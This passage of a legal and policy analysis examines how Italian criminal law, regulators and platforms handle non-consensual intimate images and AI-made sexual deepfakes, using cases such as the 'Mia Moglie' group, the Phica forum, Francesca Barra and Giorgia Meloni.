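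Enforcement is also slow. The regulator of the country where a platform is established normally handles complaints, and for most large platforms that country is Ireland. In 2025 AGCOM passed 38 user complaints to regulators abroad, 34 of them to the Irish one, and had not learned the final outcome of any. Most complaints it received were about restricted accounts and similar grievances, not intimate images, but a victim would depend on the same procedure.

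Designating Telegram a very large online platform would put it under European Commission supervision. The category is for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Telegram says it has fewer. A designated company must assess and reduce risks, submit to independent audits, and give approved researchers access to data that is not public. Researchers could then ask Telegram how many separate accounts belong to the Italian groups, instead of adding up memberships. Designation would not set a deadline for removing an individual picture or open private chats to inspection.

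### How much should platforms have to do?

AGI reported that when Telegram did nothing in 2020, PermessoNegato also turned to Apple and Google. In 2025, the association told AGCOM that immediate removal and preventive hashing produce the best results. Both actions are consistent with wanting stricter rules for companies, but neither was a proposal for a new legal duty.

Point de Contact wants companies that only host websites or provide internet access to prioritize trusted flaggers' reports too, according to INHOPE. At present only online platforms have to, so a site whose owner ignores a report can stay online, and the company renting out the server has no duty to treat the flagger's notice as urgent. Point de Contact also wants to encourage companies to actively look for NCII, and asks for a dedicated fund for trusted flaggers. This could help PermessoNegato by replacing some of its money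 from Meta and Google.

One objection to stricter duties is that platforms already remove too much. *Grandi piattaforme e moderazione dei contenuti* (2024), from NEXA, a research centre at Turin's Politecnico, used an anonymous questionnaire to collect Italian users' experiences of "online censorship". In a significant number of cases, the content they had lost was neither illegal nor against the platform's terms. ADR Center's results also support this objection. According to AGCOM, it wholly or partly overturned the platform's measure in 83.7% of its decisions and upheld it in only 7.6%.

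These numbers show that platforms make mistakes, but they don't measure how often. People who feel censored are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about censorship, and users tend to bring disputes they expect to win. Almost 59% of ADR Center's cases were about suspended or closed accounts, so its success rate is weak evidence about cases involving intimate images.

The case for removing those images first and reviewing them afterwards is strong, because a platform can restore a lawful picture a day later, but nobody can recall an intimate one that has spread for a day. Mistaken removals still do harm, particularly to adult performers who earn their living from lawful content, and a wrong hash can make every participating platform repeat the mistake. A person should therefore review disputed matches, and whoever posted the picture needs a quick way to appeal. Trusted flaggers also share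 responsibility, since AGCOM can withdraw the status from one that reports carelessly.

Privacy is the harder objection, because to catch every copy, a company would have to check the pictures in everyone's private messages. Some email and messaging providers already do this voluntarily to find child sexual abuse material, according to a Council of the EU document. Extending the checks to pictures of adults would be a much bigger step, because many adults legally send each other intimate pictures, and the software cannot tell a consensual picture from a stolen one unless the victim has already submitted its hash.

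Platforms could do a good deal against non-consensual intimate images without reading private messages. Telegram has compared public images with a database of hashes of child abuse material since 2018, and in 2024 it added hashes from outside organisations. NGOs can also report such material through automated addresses. In about five weeks of autumn 2024, the Dutch group Offlimits sent 17,554 reports, and Telegram says it banned all of that content immediately. Its safety overview describes no comparable system for adults' intimate images. Telegram evidently has the technology to check public posts against a list and the staff or software to act on an NGO's reports at once, so it could do the same with hashes that adult victims submit. This would not catch images that people trade in private chats.

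## What did the Italian cases show about the law?

PermessoNegato can ask a platform to remove an image, but only a prosecutor can pursue criminal charges against the person who posted it. Italian criminal law has two main offences that cover such images. Article 612-ter, introduced in 2019, covers real sexually explicit images. Article 612-quater, in force since 10 October 2025, covers content made or altered with AI.

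| | Article 612-ter | Article 612-quater |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Sexually explicit images or videos meant to stay private | Images, videos or voices falsified or altered with AI, sexual or not |
| Conduct | Sending, handing over, publishing or spreading them without the consent of the person shown | Handing over, publishing or otherwise spreading them without the person's consent |
| Harm | No harm needed if the offender made or stole the image; anyone else must intend to harm the person shown | The spreading must cause "unjust harm" |
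| Deception | Not needed | The content must be capable of passing as genuine |
| Penalty | One to six years in prison and a fine of €5,000 to €15,000 | One to five years in prison |
| Complaint | Normally from the victim, within six months | Normally from the victim, within the ordinary three months |

The penalties for real images appear in a bill before the Camera dei deputati (2025). Its drafters argued that existing measures did not fully cover the production and organised sharing of deepfakes, or solve the delays in removing them.

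### Stolen photographs: "Mia Moglie" and Phica

"Mia Moglie" ("my wife") was a Facebook group with about 32,000 members, according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. Men posted pictures of women undressed, asleep or in intimate moments, often apparently without the women's knowledge. Meta closed the group in August 2025. It told the Italian news agency ANSA that the group had broken its rules against the sexual exploitation of adults. Meta also said it may give the police information about content that incites rape.

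Article 612-ter applies more easily to the husband in such a group than to the other members. If he took an explicit picture of his wife and posted it without asking her, the prosecution doesn't have to prove that he meant to harm her. But someone who saved the picture and posted it elsewhere commits the offence only if he did so in order to harm her, and he can say that he did it for amusement.

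The complaint rule is a bigger obstacle. A woman photographed in her sleep may never learn that the picture exists, and without her complaint the police usually cannot proceed. The rule protects some victims who would rather avoid a trial, which can draw attention to the images. But it works badly when the offender lives with the victim and she has no reason to look for the group.

Many of the pictures on Phica, a forum, came from social media or public events, according to the Sardinian newspaper L'Unione Sarda. On 24 August 2025, the content creator Anna Madaro set off a wave of reports about the forum, and its operators closed it four days later. In a statement carried by the news agency LaPresse (2025), they said they had failed to stop "toxic behaviors" in time. They also said they had worked with the police for over 20 years, according to the news agency Prima Pagina News. Prima Pagina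 News also reported that the Postal Police, Italy's cybercrime force, had received hundreds of complaints about the two cases.

Many of the Phica photographs were not intimate. A picture of a mayor at a public event is neither sexually explicit nor private, so Article 612-ter does not cover it, even if the comments underneath it are obscene. This helps explain why Rome prosecutors were considering defamation and extortion as well as Article 612-ter, as reported in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Sexist sites* (2025). Sara Funaro, the mayor of Florence, found her own photos on the forum and filed a complaint, which she said was for all women. She urged others to file complaints too.

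The prosecutors were already investigating "Mia Moglie" and were considering adding Phica to the case. A joint investigation could help identify people who used both, but each victim's picture still has to meet the legal definition of an offence.

L'Indipendente's *Il caso Mia Moglie e la verità scomoda sulla censura dei social* (2025) asked why such spaces had escaped moderation for years when platforms quickly remove posts about Palestine or suicide. The comparison works better for Facebook than for Phica, which ran its own site and had no outside moderator. Meta's rules already prohibited the group, and Meta could close it without a new criminal offence.

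Parliament then raised the penalties. Under the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Legge 2 dicembre 2025, n. 181* (2025), the sentence for an Article 612-ter offence rises by between a third and two thirds if the offender acted out of hatred, discrimination or a wish to dominate a woman because she is a woman. The same increase applies if he acted over her refusal to start or continue a relationship. A six-year sentence could become one of eight to ten years. The change took effect on 17 December 2025, so it does not apply to anything posted in the two August cases.

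The same law did not change Article 612-quater. A man who posts a real nude of a woman because she left him now risks up to ten years in prison, but only up to five if the image is a convincing fake. The penalty is lower even though people who see the fake may think the same of her as they would if it were real.

### AI-made nudes: Francesca Barra and the forum of October 2025

In October 2025 the journalist and writer Francesca Barra found AI-made nudes of herself on a forum. Il Sole 24 Ore's *New sexist site* describes 46 pages of fabricated images of well-known Italian women. Users had made them from pictures taken in television studios, at the beach or at the stadium. New members only had to declare that they were adults. The Postal Police opened an inquiry.

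Barra called the images a theft of "the body" and of the freedom to be seen as one is. The writer Selvaggia Lucarelli, who also appeared on the forum, compared the pictures to photomontages and said she had not been terribly upset. But she objected to newspapers printing the forum's name, because that would bring in more visitors. Flora made the same argument about Telegram groups in 2020.

Petroselli and Migliorelli, in *La preda e il cacciatore (algoritmico)*, criticise public reactions to the Barra case that treat the artificial origin of the images as an excuse. They think the offence is exposing someone by force, whether or not the body is hers. Lucarelli is entitled to her own reaction, but it can't settle how serious the act is for other people. Unlike a television personality, a schoolgirl may not have an audience that will believe her when she says a picture is fake.

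Before the new offence, Italian law offered no clear or direct remedy for such images of adults, as Guagliano (2025) wrote that April in *Violenza virtuale, danno reale*. Article 612-ter doesn't mention manipulated images, but the rules on child pornography do, which suggests that Parliament did not mean the article to cover them. A 2021 bill in the Camera dei deputati, written specifically for manipulated nudes, would have punished spreading them with two to seven years in prison, a higher penalty than Parliament eventually chose.

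Licia Ronzulli, a deputy president of the Senate, said after Barra's complaint that the people responsible would now face up to five years in prison. This was partly wrong, because some of the images had been on the forum for a year and a criminal law cannot apply to acts committed before it took effect. For anything posted before 10 October 2025, prosecutors would have to rely on older offences such as defamation.

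### Testing the new offence

Picotti's *I contenuti penali della legge sull'intelligenza artificiale* examines each element of Article 612-quater. Three examples show its strengths and weaknesses.

The offence applies most clearly when someone sends a convincing fake to a group chat. It covers content generated entirely by AI as well as altered photographs, so the nude body need not be real, and sending the picture to the chat counts as spreading it. But the prosecution must also prove that the sender caused unjust harm and intended to cause it, and he may deny that intent by saying he meant it as a joke.

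Picotti argues for reading "harm" very broadly, not as financial loss alone. On that reading, a victim's distress or her isolation at school should be enough. If the person shown is under 18, the child pornography offences can also apply, with a reduced penalty for virtual images made from pictures of real minors. Prosecutors can pursue those offences without a complaint.

The offence may not cover a fake openly labelled as AI, because the content has to be capable of deceiving people about whether it is genuine. Barra's case raises this problem. The forum had a section whose title identified its pictures as AI-made, so users who saw them there presumably knew they were fake.

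A prosecutor could reasonably reply with Picotti's view that the test concerns the image itself, judged by the ordinary discernment of the people who receive it. A caption can disappear as soon as somebody copies the picture, leaving a realistic nude as deceptive as one that was never labelled. But a judge who looks only at the original post, with its label, could well acquit.

The disagreement stems from different views of the offence's purpose. Picotti thinks it protects a new right not to be deceived or adversely influenced by AI, which goes beyond privacy and sexual self-determination. On that view, a clearly labelled fake does little wrong. But the label removes only part of the injury to the woman depicted, because strangers are still looking at the image.

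The Garante considered a related question under data protection law in August 2026, when it blocked non-sexual deepfakes of the news presenter Enrico Mentana made for a satirical television programme. The alteration was hard to notice and the statements were plausible, so viewers might have taken them as authentic, according to Il Messaggero's *Enrico Mentana, il Garante della Privacy blocca i deepfake satirici*. The Garante blocked the deepfakes even though the programme was known for satire. A criminal court does not have to follow the Garante's reasoning, but could find it persuasive.

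Article 612-quater covers handing over, publishing or spreading a fake, so it does not apply to someone who makes a fake of an adult and only keeps it on a phone. If the person shown is a minor, making or possessing the fake can be a crime under the child pornography rules, even if it is never shared. Threatening to publish a fake may also be a separate offence, such as extortion if the blackmailer wants money.

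European law will probably force a change to the first of these examples. Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women, requires member states to punish people who make and then publish sexual deepfakes without consent when this is *likely* to cause serious harm. Italian law requires harm to have occurred. Picotti warns that Article 612-quater may therefore need correcting, and the deadline for complying with the directive is June 2027. The Italian offence is broader in one respect, because it also covers giving a fake to someone privately, while the directive covers only material made accessible to the public. Neither covers a fake of an adult that its maker keeps to himself.

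### Giorgia Meloni's two responses

The prime minister has dealt with sexual fakes of herself in court and, more recently, by publishing one.

The court case, in Sassari, concerns deepfake videos of Giorgia Meloni that went online in 2020. Italy had no offence for deepfakes then, so the charge is defamation. Meloni joined the trial as a civil party, which allows a victim to seek damages within the criminal proceedings, and asked for €100,000. She intends to give any damages to the fight against violence towards women. Caputo (2026) reported in *Deepfake hot con il volto di Giorgia Meloni* on 4 December 2026 that the prosecution had requested two months in prison. The verdict is due in January.

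One of the best-known people in Italy brought the case, and more than six years will have passed between the videos and the verdict. A conviction would still establish that the defendant did wrong and could compensate the victim, but it cannot change the fact that people watched the videos in 2020.

In May 2026 Meloni responded to another fake, which showed her in lingerie on a bed, by republishing it. She then used it as an example in a speech to a business association. Adnkronos' *Meloni mezza nuda sul letto?* (2026) reports that she argued content made with AI should be labelled as such, or "we have a problem". She added that Italy had made an international proposal on this.

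A label would address the political problem with that picture, which is that voters might think the prime minister had posed for it. It would do less for Barra, whose images were in a section already marked as AI. Republishing the fake is also a poor model for most victims. Meloni could correct the record in front of a national audience, but a pupil who reposted a fake of herself would mainly help it spread.

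Most recently, in October 2026, she applied to register a four-second recording of her voice as an EU trademark to protect it against cloning, according to Zitelli (2026), in *Il problema di Giorgia Meloni con gli audio deepfake è decisamente reale*. This remedy mainly helps people with well-known voices.

### What the Garante can do

The Garante has a procedure that can start before an image is shared. Under Article 144-bis of Italy's privacy code, people who have good reason to fear that someone will spread a sexually explicit image of them can report the danger to the Garante. Anyone over 14 can report without a parent. The Garante must decide within 48 hours and can order the platforms concerned to block the image.

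This suits sextortion, where the threat comes before publication, better than it suits an image that is already spreading. According to Zazoom, Flora advises that the first hours decide the outcome. A decision on the second day could come after the whole school has seen the picture, so a report to the platform shouldn't wait for it.

The procedure also fits fakes badly. Article 144-bis applies to material "meant to remain private", a phrase also found in Article 612-ter, and that phrase doesn't describe a fabricated nude well. The similar wording in Flora and Beckman's definition has the same problem. The Garante could interpret the phrase broadly, since a victim under threat needs the same help whether the image is real or fake. Parliament could also add AI-made images to the text.

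The Garante can also act against the makers of a tool. On 1 October 2025 it blocked Clothoff, a nudify app, as Petroselli and Migliorelli report. It used data protection law to stop the company behind the app, registered in the British Virgin Islands, from processing the personal data of users in Italy. The Garante did not need to find an individual offender or wait for someone to publish a picture.

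A block like this makes the tool harder to find and use, which matters for a teenager acting on impulse. It doesn't affect pictures the app has already produced, and a determined user can switch to another tool or get around the block. The company is also outside the EU, so a fine would be hard to collect.

General chatbots are even harder to deal with this way. In December 2025 and January 2026 the Garante issued warnings over Grok, the AI system built into the social network X, after users had generated sexualised images with it, some of them of minors. The owner argued that the system merely carries out users' requests. Petroselli and Migliorelli reject this, because data protection law requires companies to build in safeguards from the design stage. Grok has many lawful uses, so a warning aimed at its safeguards is more proportionate than a ban on the whole service. The case for blocking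 Clothoff was much simpler, because it existed for little besides generating sexualised images.

Italy has continued to use blocks. On 13 June 2026, the news agency Italpress reported a block on an illegal platform for sexual deepfakes in *Deepfake a sfondo sessuale, oscurata una piattaforma illecita* (2026).

### Should making a fake be a crime?

After the 2025 cases, Parliament's commission of inquiry into femicide unanimously approved a report on digital violence against women, with 20 proposals. Giostra's *Committee on Feminicide unanimously* has a headline about criminalising *generating* sexual content with AI, but the article describes an offence of *spreading* it. The difference matters because spreading a deceptive fake is already a crime under Article 612-quater, while generating one of an adult is not.

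There are good arguments for punishing people who generate sexual deepfakes, whether or not they share them. The picture uses a person sexually without her consent as soon as it exists, and she may live in fear of its release once she knows about it. The police could also act before the picture spreads, and its maker could no longer use the defence that somebody else must have leaked it.

Enforcement is the main difficulty. Other people don't normally know about a picture that stays on one phone, so the police would find most of these images by accident or while investigating something else. Looking for them would mean searching private devices. Many offenders would also be teenagers, who can be prosecuted in Italy from the age of 14. An offence limited to realistic sexual images of identifiable people who have not agreed would be easier to defend than a general ban on sexual content made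 with AI.

The EU has targeted the tools instead. Its main law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, has banned AI nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material since 2 December 2026. Picotti notes that the Act's existing fines for prohibited practices go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

Acting against one supplier can prevent thousands of images, so it is more efficient than prosecuting users one at a time. The ban should also give regulators a firmer legal basis than the data protection rules that the Garante used against Clothoff. However, the AI Act's duties do not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so national criminal law still governs pupils who make fakes. Suppliers who hide their identity or work through Telegram bots will be as hard to reach as before. The ban has applied for only three days, so it is too early to judge it.

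### Punishment or faster removal?

The commission's other proposals that Giostra lists include suspending the profiles of people who spread such images, extending image hashing to all sites, giving AGCOM more power over platforms based abroad and appointing trusted flaggers faster. Most of these other proposals would not create new crimes. Hashing is one of the two methods that PermessoNegato told AGCOM produced the best results.

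That does not mean the association proposed or endorsed it. It is unclear what legal changes Flora and PermessoNegato want, or what position either takes on these four cases, so none of the reforms can be credited to them. Both have stressed speed and the blocking of copies, which concern removal more than sentencing.

Picotti argues that criminal law should be the last resort. He regards Law 132 of 2025, which introduced Article 612-quater, as an important step, but criticises its tendency to answer every problem with new crimes and longer sentences. The Italian cases support him by showing how slow prosecution can be. Meta could close "Mia Moglie" with one decision, while the Sassari verdict is due more than six years after the videos went online.

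But removal leaves the offender free to post again, and MyJoyOnline reported that many Italians feared similar groups would replace "Mia Moglie". Only criminal investigators can seize the phones and servers that show who took a picture and who sold it. Some victims also want a court to say publicly that they were wronged, which a platform's removal notice doesn't do.

The two remedies therefore serve different purposes, and some of their gaps are more urgent than others. Italy already has prison terms of up to five or six years for spreading these images, and raising them would not help a woman who doesn't know that images of her are on a forum. Removing the need to prove actual harm from Article 612-quater, and making clear that a label is no defence for a realistic sexual fake, would help more victims than longer sentences. So would requiring platforms to act within a set number of hours,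 which neither article does.
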